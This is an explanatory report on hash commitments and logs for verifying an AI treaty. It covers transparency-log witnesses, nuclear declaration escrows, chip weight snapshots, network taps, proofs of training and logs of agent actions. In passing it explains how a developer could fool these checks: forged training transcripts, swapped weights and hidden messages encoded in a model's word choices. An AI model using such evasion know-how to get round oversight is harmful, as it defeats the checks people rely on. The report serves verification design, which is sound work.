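Gossip works only if people with different versions compare them. Slides published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) reject it as a defence against a compromised system and recommend witnesses instead. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness countersigns a root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. The witness never examines the records, which would suit a developer that wants to keep them secret, but this means it can't tell whether they are true.

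A single witness can't rule out a split view. In a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, a participant explained that a countersignature shows only that nobody presented a conflicting version of the log to that witness. The specification *tlog cosignature* therefore lets users require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

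A larger quorum makes it harder for a developer to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. Any two groups of *M* witnesses chosen from *N* share at least 2*M* − *N* members, and an honest witness will not sign both versions. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, the developer needs only one corrupt witness to get both versions signed. With a quorum of four, the developer needs three, but the log stalls whenever two of the five witnesses are offline.

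The independence of the witnesses matters more than their number. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 devices run by trusted custodians around the world, but a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, and transparency.dev calls for more independent organisations. A treaty might make independence easier to achieve, because rival governments could serve as witnesses and neither would want to help the other's developers cheat.

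Haber and Stornetta had already proposed a way to stop a forger from choosing accomplices as witnesses. In their second scheme, the document's hash determines a random selection of *k* users, who must all sign the time. If half of all users were corrupt and *k* were 40, a forger would need about a trillion attempts to find a document whose hash selected only accomplices. The scheme requires many users, and a treaty would probably have only a handful of witnesses.

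### Certificate Transparency in operation

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for someone else's site. Chrome and Apple's browsers therefore accept only certificates with receipts from approved logs, and site owners search those logs for certificates they never requested. Browser makers have stopped trusting several authorities as a result.

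One of these logs, Nimbus2026, held 5.51 billion certificates in July 2026 and was growing by about 610,000 an hour, according to its operator, Cloudflare. An inclusion proof in a tree of that size needs at most 33 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte of data. A developer's documents are unlikely to exceed what the same technology can handle.

One failure of a Certificate Transparency log shows how outsiders can notice a change. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log named Yeti 2022 and computed a root that did not match the one the log's operator had signed. Andrew Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) recounts how he reported his program's alert and traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. He computed the correct hash of that entry and flipped its bits one at a time until he found a version that fitted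 the tree. A single bit had changed before the operator signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

Ayer found one wrong bit among 65 million entries without access to the operator's machines. The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed a root hash for the log at that length, and finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash was infeasible. The operator stopped accepting entries, and browser makers prepared to drop the log.

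A treaty inspector without the records could repeat only part of that check. The inspector could store all the salted commitments, which take 32 megabytes per million, and recompute the root from them. But if a bit flipped before the developer calculated a commitment, only someone with the original record and salt could detect the error. A genuine leaked record might then fail to match its commitment, unless the developer had rechecked its records soon after logging them.

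Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. It attributes none to deliberate falsification by an operator, although the causes of four are unknown. Accidents and software bugs can therefore produce the same mismatch as fraud, and a treaty would need a procedure for distinguishing them from fraud.

In six cases the operator had issued a receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate to the tree. Ayer recommends that logs issue a receipt only after they have signed and stored a root that includes the new entry. Let's Encrypt (2025) describes newer logs that hold each submission until it is in the tree, which makes the reply slightly slower. The same rule would suit a developer's log, because a receipt issued earlier is only a promise to record the entry.

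Websites kept working despite these failures because each certificate carries receipts from several logs, two to five under the browser rules in force in 2021. A treaty could likewise require the developer to send every commitment to two logs run by different operators, so that a genuine document could still be verified if one log's entry were corrupted.

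## What did nuclear arms-control researchers propose to commit in advance?

Nuclear arms-control researchers proposed that states commit to lists of their nuclear sites, warheads and empty missile silos. A state would fix a list's content long before it was ready to show it, and a rival's inspectors would check the entries one at a time as relations improved. Nuclear states face much the same problem as AI developers, because their records are too sensitive to hand over now and nobody would trust a version written later.

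*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) reports that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested commitments for NATO and Soviet troop deployments as early as 1990. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains why committing early matters. States tend to start with rough totals and add detail as trust grows. But rough totals are easy to falsify, and by the time states are willing to exchange details, they can no longer check what happened in the meantime. A state that hands over hashes of a detailed list at the outset has to decide then whether to tell the truth, without knowing which entries inspectors will later ask to see.

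The Council also suggested adding dummy entries to hide the number of weapons, and writing software that would send a new hash whenever the official weapons database changed. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) added that a state with early commitments could later prove the history of an individual warhead. Governments were far more cautious. In 1995 the United States offered Russia a draft agreement to exchange stockpile totals in confidence, but Russia declined to discuss it.

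### One sheet of paper for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) turned the idea into a design for talks with North Korea. The United States had asked for the location of every weapon and facility at the start. For North Korea, that meant giving an enemy a list of targets it could keep if the talks collapsed. Under the design, North Korean diplomats would instead bring a single hash of 256 or 512 bits, short enough to write on a sheet of paper. The hash would be the root of a Merkle tree containing the full declaration, which North Korea would open entry by entry as it received concessions.

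Unusually, every place in the country has its own leaf in this tree, whether or not anything is there. Philippe and colleagues use a grid from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, roughly a mile, this gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Probably only 100 to 200 of them would hold a site to declare. The other leaves commit to "nothing here", each with its own random number, so an outsider can't tell an empty leaf from a full one.

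Each leaf also has layers. In simplified form, the commitment for a site is

*c* = *H*(*r*ₛ ‖ *r*ᵢ ‖ *m*₀ ‖ *H*(*m*₁)),

where *r*ₛ is the state's secret random number, *r*ᵢ is a random number from the inspectors, *m*₀ gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, and *m*₁ gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The state can open the outer layer and show only the hash of *m*₁, leaving the inventory secret until just before an inspection. The inner layer needs a salt of its own, since a warhead count is easy to guess. A developer could use the same structure to reveal that a document is a training summary from March while keeping its figures hidden.

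The state can't have computed *c* before it received the inspectors' number, *r*ᵢ, so it must have made the commitment between then and the handover. If an inspector sent an AI developer a new number every Monday and required a root by that evening, the developer could not prepare a year's commitments in advance.

For declarations that change, Philippe and colleagues suggest a new signed commitment each period, linked to the previous one in a hash chain.

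### A challenge at an undeclared site

Suppose satellite images show fresh tunnelling at 40° north, 127° east, a place North Korea has never mentioned. The point lies 180 minutes east and 210 minutes south of the grid's north-west corner. In binary, these numbers are 010110100 and 011010010. Joined together, their 18 digits give the route from the root of the tree to one leaf, with one turn at each level. The United States sends the coordinates, and North Korea opens that leaf and supplies the 18 hashes that connect it to the root.

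If the leaf contains a site, North Korea had declared it before anyone asked, and the two sides plan a later inspection to check the details. If the leaf contains "nothing here", North Korea has proved that it did not declare a site there. It must then accept a special inspection to show that the tunnelling has no banned purpose. Inspectors who find an ordinary mine can drop the matter. If they find a missile store, the root proves that the supposedly complete declaration was false, and North Korea can't claim it had listed the store all along. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives the state a reason to declare everything from the start.

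A developer can't answer such a challenge with an ordinary log, because proving that a record is absent would require opening every entry. With the grid, opening a single leaf is enough, because the coordinates determine where the entry must be. Proof of absence therefore depends on both sides agreeing in advance on a complete list of places where something could be.

Philippe and colleagues would prefer inspectors to choose sites at random, but they accept that North Korea might insist on its own order and begin with sites the United States already knows. Inspectors would learn less from checking those entries, because even a state that planned to cheat would declare them correctly.

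### Passports for warheads

Warheads move, go in for maintenance and lose parts, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. A team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California designed a "passport" that records each warhead's history. With State Department funding, the team showed a prototype to US officials and outside experts in December 2022 (Brown 2023, *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*). The prototype contained 50 invented American and Russian passports and 50 sample challenges. Inspectors could base a challenge on old intelligence without having to say what they already knew.

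Perry, who worked on the prototype, published the full protocol with Daniil Zhukov in 2025. Each event in a warhead's life adds a row with the date, location, status, operation, people responsible and the hash of the previous row. The state salts and hashes every field separately and joins the results in a small Merkle tree, so it can later reveal the location but not the date. The commitments are unlabelled, so the other side can't tell which of them concern the same warhead, or how many warheads there are.

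In Perry's example, the United States marks a warhead inactive at its Pantex plant in Texas and later records maintenance on it. Russia receives the two commitments among many others and challenges the second. The United States then reveals the location, operation and previous hash in that commitment. Russia learns that maintenance took place at Pantex and that the earlier commitment concerned the same warhead. Because the treaty limits which events can follow which, Russia can also infer that the warhead was already at Pantex and inactive.

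The state sends a zero-knowledge proof with every commitment, which shows that the hidden row obeys the agreed rules without revealing the row. One rule might require a rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the state can't produce the normal proof, so it flags an exception and reveals its explanation for the other side to judge. A developer's log would need a similar provision, because genuine records also contain oddities.

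The prototype software takes 157 milliseconds to commit to a row and less than 25 milliseconds to check a proof, but about 37 minutes to create one. Perry estimates that 10,000 updates a day over 30 years would need 22.3 gigabytes of storage. But creating 10,000 proofs a day would require about 260 of the test machines running continuously.

Neither the commitments nor the proofs show that the rows are true. Perry relies on the fact that both countries already keep warhead databases for their own use, and that a state keeping a second, false database would risk losing track of real weapons. William Moon, who led the demonstration, said the system would track only declared warheads and would still need inspections, though perhaps fewer.

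Based on earlier talks with Russia's defence ministry, Moon expected states to report an event 30 to 90 days after it ended, while Perry's protocol requires a commitment as soon as the event occurs. The same delay for AI records would give a developer up to 90 days to rewrite a leaked record.

### Empty silos without a treaty

In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Patton and Podvig propose a scheme that a state could run alone. The state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes a list of all 300 silos, along with salted hashes of a secret list of 200 empty ones. Every six months, random numbers from a public source, such as a University of Chile service that draws partly on earthquake signals, determine which two entries from the secret list the state must reveal. The state then shows that one of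 those two silos is empty, either by leaving its cover open for commercial satellites or by livestreaming the inside.

A state with only 150 empty silos could cheat by listing 50 of them twice. Patton and Podvig propose opening two entries in each draw to guard against this, but each draw has only a 1 in 400 chance of exposing a duplicate. A tree with one leaf per silo would rule out duplicates, but random draws would then sometimes reveal a loaded silo.

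The worked example in the report's appendix uses salts of only ten digits and shortens each hash to eight characters, or 32 bits, which it wrongly gives as the output length of SHA-256. By trying all ten billion salts, which takes a graphics card seconds, a state could usually find one that made an entry's hash match a different silo. Full-length hashes would prevent this, but outsiders could still read the secret list by trying every salt.

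Patton and Podvig outline field experiments but report no results. No arms-control treaty appears to use their scheme, the warhead passports, or the North Korean escrow, so the closest thing to operating experience is the passport prototype, which used invented data.

### Keeping a commitment sound for decades

In 2005 the National Research Council gave SHA-1 as its example of a secure hash function. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. A state that used SHA-1 after that could have written two versions of a record with the same hash and later revealed whichever suited it. Commitments made in 2005 would have been more secure, because the 2017 method has to create both documents together. Philippe and colleagues note that a collision attack would threaten past declarations only if it also let a cheater produce a different record that matched an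 existing hash.

One protection is to use two hash functions at once. The passport protocol does this partly because the United States and Russia each suspect the other's standards of containing a back door. It joins the output of the American SHA-256 to that of a Russian function, GOST:

*H*(*x*) = SHA-256(*x*) ‖ GOST(*x*).

If a commitment joins the hashes from two functions, a cheat could substitute a different record only by finding two records that have the same hash under both functions. A treaty between the United States and China could pair SHA-256 with SM3, the Chinese standard. Simple joining protects secrecy less well, because if either function leaked information about a record, the commitment would too. Philippe and colleagues refer to more complex combinations that keep each required property as long as at least one of the functions has it.

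The researchers also suggest regenerating the commitments with new hash functions if doubts arise about the old ones. A developer would have to do this while the old function was still sound, and would need every original record and salt. It would have to rehash the records themselves, because if it hashed only the old root, the link between each record and that root would still depend on the old function. During the changeover, the inspector should also choose some entries for the developer to open, to check that the old and new commitments were made from the same text.

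### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

Recent discoveries by AI companies seem to matter more for signatures than for hashes, although the public evidence is incomplete. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, which underlies several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers judged that the research did not threaten systems in use. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

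A separate announcement on 2 December caused more alarm. US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the affected systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of sensitive systems to look for certain signing and key-exchange methods, including many elliptic curves and pairing-based cryptography. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes a passage from this guidance that lists no hash functions.

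Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. This is an informed reading of the NSA's guidance, not a disclosure. Garrett points out that the NSA also leaves methods off its approved list for reasons other than insecurity.

If Valsorda is right, old hashes still fix the content of the records, but elliptic-curve signatures no longer reliably show who delivered them. A forger could invent a root and sign it in the developer's name, and the developer could disown a real root by blaming a forger. The developer could prevent this by re-signing a list of all its past roots with a newer method before any dispute arises. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out NIST's approach to such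 a change.

Valsorda considers one of the new signature standards, ML-DSA, sound. Another, SLH-DSA, depends only on hash functions, so a log that used it would not rely on any other kind of mathematics. ML-DSA signatures take up to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. With the largest signatures, a year of daily signed roots would grow from about 35 kilobytes to 1.7 megabytes, which is still trivial to store.

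The passport protocol has another weakness because its zero-knowledge proofs are pairing-based. A state that could break them could forge a proof that a row obeyed the treaty when it did not. The commitment to that row would still be binding, so a later challenge could reveal the violation.

### A memo has no coordinates

When North Korea opens a leaf, inspectors can travel to the site and count what is there. Each accurate entry makes the unopened ones more believable. The engineer's training summary, however, describes a run that may have ended months ago. Inspectors can visit the data centre, but its chips will be doing other work by then, so the visit will not show whether the summary's total is right. The developer may also control the other evidence, such as chip-use records and access to staff.

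Developers' documents also have no equivalent of the map coordinates that identify a nuclear site whatever the state calls it. A developer can file a training summary as meeting notes, split it among three documents or leave it in a chat. If inspectors ask for the summary and the developer finds nothing, the inspectors may have asked for the wrong title.

Computer time is easier to map. A developer with 10,000 chips could record either a job or "idle" in one leaf per chip for each of the 8,760 hours in a year. That makes 87.6 million leaves, and a proof for any one of them would need only 27 hashes. Inspectors could then challenge any chip and hour much as they would challenge a point on the North Korean map. They could not do the same for the engineer's memo, because nobody can list in advance every document that staff might write.

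## How could training runs and data-centre activity be committed?

Chips could hash a model while they train it, or devices on a data centre's cables could hash everything that enters and leaves. In both designs, the equipment makes the commitments as the work happens, so nobody has to decide which documents to log. But the hashes cover model weights, training data and network traffic, and an insider may well leak something else.

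### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the chip-based design. A large model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion called a shard. Training keeps updating the shards, and a different run is extremely unlikely to produce an identical shard.

The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip at random moments, copy the shard to the developer's storage and compute

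*h* = *H*(*ω*),

where *ω* is the shard. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware then either stores *h* in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts. If it uses the server, the chip waits for a receipt before it resumes. The server would be more useful in a dispute over a leak, because the inspector would already hold the hash.

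Shavit's formula includes no salt, but a shard hardly needs one because it contains millions or billions of values, far too many for anyone to guess.

A developer with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its firmware. But most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors would physically examine a random sample. For each chip, they would check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. To detect a forbidden run, they would need to find only one chip used in it.

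### How many chips to inspect

To catch a forbidden run with probability *p*, inspectors must sample at least *s* chips in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ / *T*), where *q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*f T*ₘ)).

Here *H* stands for the size of the run, not the hash function. The values below come from the row of Shavit's table for Chinchilla-280B, a projected model.

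| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Arithmetic operations in the run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an Nvidia H100) |
| *T* | Length of the run | 365 days |
| *C* | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| *p* | Chance of catching the run | 90% |

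The run needs *H*/*aT* chips, or 314 of the 100,000, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31% chance of having taken part. A chip that did take part has a 95% chance of having saved at least one snapshot in 30 days. The chance *q* that a randomly chosen chip took part and saved a snapshot is therefore about 0.3%. Inspectors who sample *n* chips miss the run with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when *n* reaches 771. Over a year, that is about 63 chips every 30 days.

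The same row gives 7 samples a year for a developer with 1,000 chips and 77,200 for one with 10 million. (The table's caption gives the run's length as 30 days, but the figures can be reproduced only if the run lasts a year and the monitoring period is 30 days.) Bigger runs use more chips, so they are easier to catch. For a developer with 100,000 chips, catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations takes 60 samples a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes 24,300.

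The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2*H*. A snapshot from the first *H* operations isn't incriminating, since the developer could have stopped there. The run in the engineer's summary, at twice the treaty limit, would only just qualify. The calculation doesn't cover chips that the treaty exempts or that the developer hides.

### The training transcript

A hash of one shard doesn't tell an inspector what the run was for or how large it was. The developer therefore keeps a training transcript,

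*𝕋* = {*M*, *D*, *W*},

where *M* is the settings needed to repeat the run, including the random seed, *D* is the training data in the order the model received it, and *W* is a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the full weights. With each snapshot hash the developer reports hashes of the matching transcript. Later it has to show that the transcript really leads to that shard.

Shavit proposes checking the training transcript on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the transcript there, and the cluster checks it against the reported hashes. Agreed programs then test whether the training run complied with the treaty, for example by adding up the computation used. The inspector learns the results without seeing the data or the weights.

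Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the cluster repeats only parts of it. The method, Proof-of-Learning, dates from 2021, when Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed it to help developers prove that they had trained a particular model. The inspector picks two checkpoints that are *k* steps apart. Starting from the earlier one, the cluster trains on the recorded data and compares its result, *W*′, with the recorded checkpoint:

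‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < *ε*.

The tolerance *ε* is necessary because small hardware differences make even honest repetitions drift apart, so their hashes would not match.

### Forged transcripts

The tolerance can let some forgeries pass. Shavit acknowledged that by 2023 researchers had found ways to pass the Proof-of-Learning test with false transcripts. Jia and others from the original team also wrote a critique, which *SciCheck* (2026) lists as "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think".

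A treaty needs a tougher test than the one Jia's team designed, because the developer knows the true transcript, which an outside thief would not, and might be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the run. The crudest forgery is to claim that the shard was only the random starting weights and that training had not begun. Shavit would require developers to generate starting weights from a short seed with a known method, so that inspectors can check them. The same rule would stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

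As a more general defence, the firmware could log a hash of the settings and training data at the start of the run, when nobody knows which weights the snapshots will capture. The developer then can't choose false data that would lead to those weights. This suits a fixed dataset, but Shavit sees no obvious way to extend it to forms of reinforcement learning that generate their training data during the run.

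Newer tests are harder to evade. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, instead of the weights themselves. It measures how much gradients vary when the same work is honestly repeated on different chips, and treats anything outside that range as cheating. It caught every attack tested, including skipped data, reduced precision and an attack designed to stay within the permitted range. That last attack got past Proof-of-Learning in at least one setting. With fixed training settings, OVIG wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work.

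OVIG is meant for a customer who pays another company to adapt a model and specifies the procedure in advance. It doesn't keep the training data private during a dispute, which would probably make it unacceptable to a developer under a treaty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes proof of training as "requires R&D", the category for mechanisms that are plausible but have no working prototype. Proof of training is also among the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most.

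### Hashing the traffic instead

Shavit's design works only if inspectors can trust the firmware on a rival's chips. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the hashing from the chips to the network cables. They assume that guards and sensors have isolated the cluster, so all its traffic must pass through a gateway containing network taps. The gateway would normally sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so that it can hash the traffic in readable form.

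The inspector's processor hashes the packets in fixed groups and sends out only the hashes. A passive glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the developer a copy of the signal. The developer can recompute the hashes to confirm that the inspector's device isn't sending out secrets. Both sides store the hashes and record when they arrived, and neither has to trust the other's chips.

The gateway also has to stop the developer from hiding messages in details such as packet timing or unused header fields. It releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the unused fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two to generate these random numbers.

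The developer keeps the plaintext and a manifest, an index linking each hash to the traffic it covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 fall under the next hash. If the inspector challenges the first hash, the developer can see from the manifest that it must produce both requests and the relevant parts of both answers.

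Inspectors can choose their challenges at random, months later. With 3,200 challenges, they have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records, however big the data centre is.

The taps don't add a salt (random data that makes a hash's input harder to guess), so each hash has to cover a large enough group of packets. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and read the model's answers by looking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover plausible sequences of just under seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

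### One request, from capture to verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows a single request through a fuller version of the system. The request could be a customer asking a model to fix a computer program.

1. The request enters over the tapped cable and the answer leaves the same way, alongside file transfers and other customers' traffic.
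2. The tap hashes this stream in groups of packets, without recognising where the request or the answer begins.
3. The hashes leave through the split fibre, and both sides store them.
4. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, keeps the plaintext and updates the manifest.
5. Months later, the inspector picks some of these hashes and sends a challenge over a one-way link.
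6. The developer loads the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details of the computation into an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.
7. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, separately reassemble the request and check the traffic against the hashes. They then run the model again to see whether it gives the same answer.
8. The computers check whether the treaty permits the model and this use of it. If they agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it need contain only the challenged hashes.

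The process can stop early in three ways. If the developer can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the challenge. If the model gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the developer may have described the computation falsely or the equipment may be faulty. They must also investigate if the computers disagree with each other, and in that case no verdict leaves the room. Cankaya warns that a mismatch can come from a flipped bit as well as from cheating, and wants the parties to agree in advance on how to tell the difference.

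Step 7 requires the computers to reproduce the original answer exactly, so they need the chip type, the weights, the software versions, the way the developer divided the work among chips, and the number of requests the model was processing together. Cankaya has used these details to reproduce the rounding of one small model, Qwen3 4B, in software. He describes the program as a proof of concept, not yet optimised for speed.

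### What engineers have built so far

No one has reported a working gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They say the design still needs empirical validation, and expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration.

Many of the necessary parts already exist. Germany's stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages at high speed. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built hidden-message removal into the fixed circuits that a treaty would probably require. Engineers also have to decide how many packets each hash should cover and how to securely install and power the taps that copy the traffic.

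Storage looks manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would, in the worst case, need to store 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of plaintext a year. They estimate that this would cost less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Training is harder to monitor this way than answering requests. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so a tap can record the modest traffic in and out of each group. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results over much faster internal links. Inspectors could tap those links, perhaps by sampling the light at random, or put a single boundary around the whole cluster. A tap on that boundary would record data going in and checkpoints coming out, but not the training itself.

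### Limiting unexplained output

A developer can hide a secret workload even when the record of traffic is perfect, by encoding the workload's results in ordinary answers. A model can often continue a sentence in several ways, so the choice of words could serve as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past a check that reruns the model. With 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

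*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring this leakage. All traffic passes through a device that commits to it in encrypted form. The inspector picks outputs at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted them. Better predictions leave less room for hidden results. The paper outlines a plan for a prototype but reports no measurements.

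Encrypting the traffic before hashing it would make leaks harder to check, because an engineer who copied an answer in readable form would also need the encryption key and the exact settings to recreate the encrypted text that the device had hashed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof that the developer followed the committed procedure could remove the need for a trusted cluster or an auditing room. Earlier estimates put the extra work at around 500,000 times the work of the training itself. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a different design could reduce the overhead on training to between 2% and 10%.

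Before the run, the developer would publish

*c* = *H*(*H*(*A*) ‖ *R*(*D*) ‖ *R*(*W*₀)),

where *A* describes the model and the training procedure, *R*(*D*) is the Merkle root of the dataset and *R*(*W*₀) is the root of the starting weights. At every training step the chips would compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer of the model, and link them in a hash chain. Taps on the cables between machines would add independent evidence, since a developer working alone could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

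When an auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it and proves that a random sample of the values follows from the committed ones. With 4,605 samples, an error affecting 1% of the values would escape detection about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The developer could also commit to a maximum amount of computation at the start. Each proof would update a running total and show that the total was still below the maximum.

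Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept for this plan is about 36 months away, and they list 13 unsolved problems. They have not yet covered reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), although both are common among leading systems.

They consider the riskiest step to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated one. Yet they also describe zkDL, which handled training for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and VeriLoRA, which proved single fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also calls zkDL tangible progress. The missing result is presumably a proof about the rounded arithmetic that chips perform, because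 the earlier systems first convert the model to simpler arithmetic.

### What would a leaked file match?

These designs are meant for auditing computation, so how they would handle a leak has to be inferred from what they hash.

| Leaked item | Shavit | Cankaya and colleagues | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes, if the transcript has a separate hash for each checkpoint | Only with the traffic around it | Yes, with an inclusion proof |
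| Piece of training data | Yes, if it has its own hash | Only with the traffic around it | Yes, with an inclusion proof |
| Loss curve, dashboard image or run summary | No | Only if it crossed the tapped cable, and with the traffic around it | No |

A leaked checkpoint probably wouldn't match one of Shavit's chip snapshots. If 10,000 chips each save a snapshot every ten days on average, the cluster produces one about every 86 seconds. With ten-second training steps, only about one step in nine would have a snapshot, and it would cover only one chip's share of the weights. The inspector would also have to split the leaked file exactly as the developer had divided the model.

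The transcript is more promising because it contains whole checkpoints. But if the developer hashed it as a single file, an engineer would have to leak all of it to get a match. A Merkle tree with one leaf for each checkpoint and each batch of data would let inspectors check a single item. A matching checkpoint would also be stronger evidence than a matching memo, because inspectors could test what the model can do and rerun part of the training to check the developer's account of it.

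With network taps, the inspector has to find which groups of packets carried a leaked file before checking it. Suppose the engineer leaks a 300-kilobyte log that someone once downloaded from the cluster. The log would have filled about 200 packets, mixed with other traffic and spread over at least two groups of 150. The inspector can't recompute the groups' hashes from the log alone, because each hash also covers other packets in its group. The manifest should show which groups contained the log, and the developer could then supply the missing packets in the auditing room.

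A guilty developer might leave the log out of the manifest or give it a misleading label. But if the inspector challenged the right period, the developer would still have to produce traffic that matched the hashes, and the auditing computers could search that traffic for the log. Finding the right period would be hard. By Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case figures, a large cluster sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or 144 terabytes an hour. An engineer who noted the minute of the download would reduce the search to 2.4 terabytes. Inspectors would also want a hash of each day's manifest.

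The four-page summary would probably not match any committed hash. If the engineer wrote it on an office laptop, it never passed through the cluster's taps, and it isn't part of the weights or the training data. An image of a loss curve, which plots how a model's errors fall during training, would probably not match either. If the cluster sent the underlying numbers to an outside monitoring service, the tap would have hashed those numbers, but not the image a browser drew from them.

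Inspectors could still use the summary's dates to choose which snapshots or traffic to challenge. A verified transcript would show how much computation the run used, and inspectors could check a loss curve by repeating a few sections of the training and comparing the errors. If the figures agreed, the summary's claims would be true whoever had written it. But to show that the summary came from the developer, inspectors would need a hash that the developer had made of it.

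## How could internal documents and AI agents' actions be committed?

A developer's mail servers, document stores and agent software could hash each record as soon as it exists and pass regular roots to the inspector. Such a log would cover the engineer's four-page summary, which hashing at the chips or cables would probably miss. Researchers have already built and measured logs of this kind for AI agents. Nobody appears to have published a design for an AI developer's email, memos and test results, but one could combine existing parts like this:

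| Record | Where to hash it | When | What to hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Mail server | On sending | Whole message, and each attachment separately |
| Chat | Chat server | On posting, editing or deleting | Message with sender, channel and time |
| Memo | Document store | On sharing or downloading, and every night | Exact file and its plain text |
| Safety test results | Testing software | At the start and end of each test | Settings, then raw answers and scores |
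| Compute-allocation table | Cluster scheduler | At every change | Project, chips and dates, in a fixed order |
| Agent transcript | Gateway between the agent, its model and its tools | At every step | Each message and action |

A separate hash for each email attachment would let an inspector check a memo that somebody had saved without the email, which DKIM can't do. Logging the start of each safety test would make it harder to leave out a test with an unwelcome result, because the log would contain a start entry with no matching end entry.

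### Why the server should compute the hash

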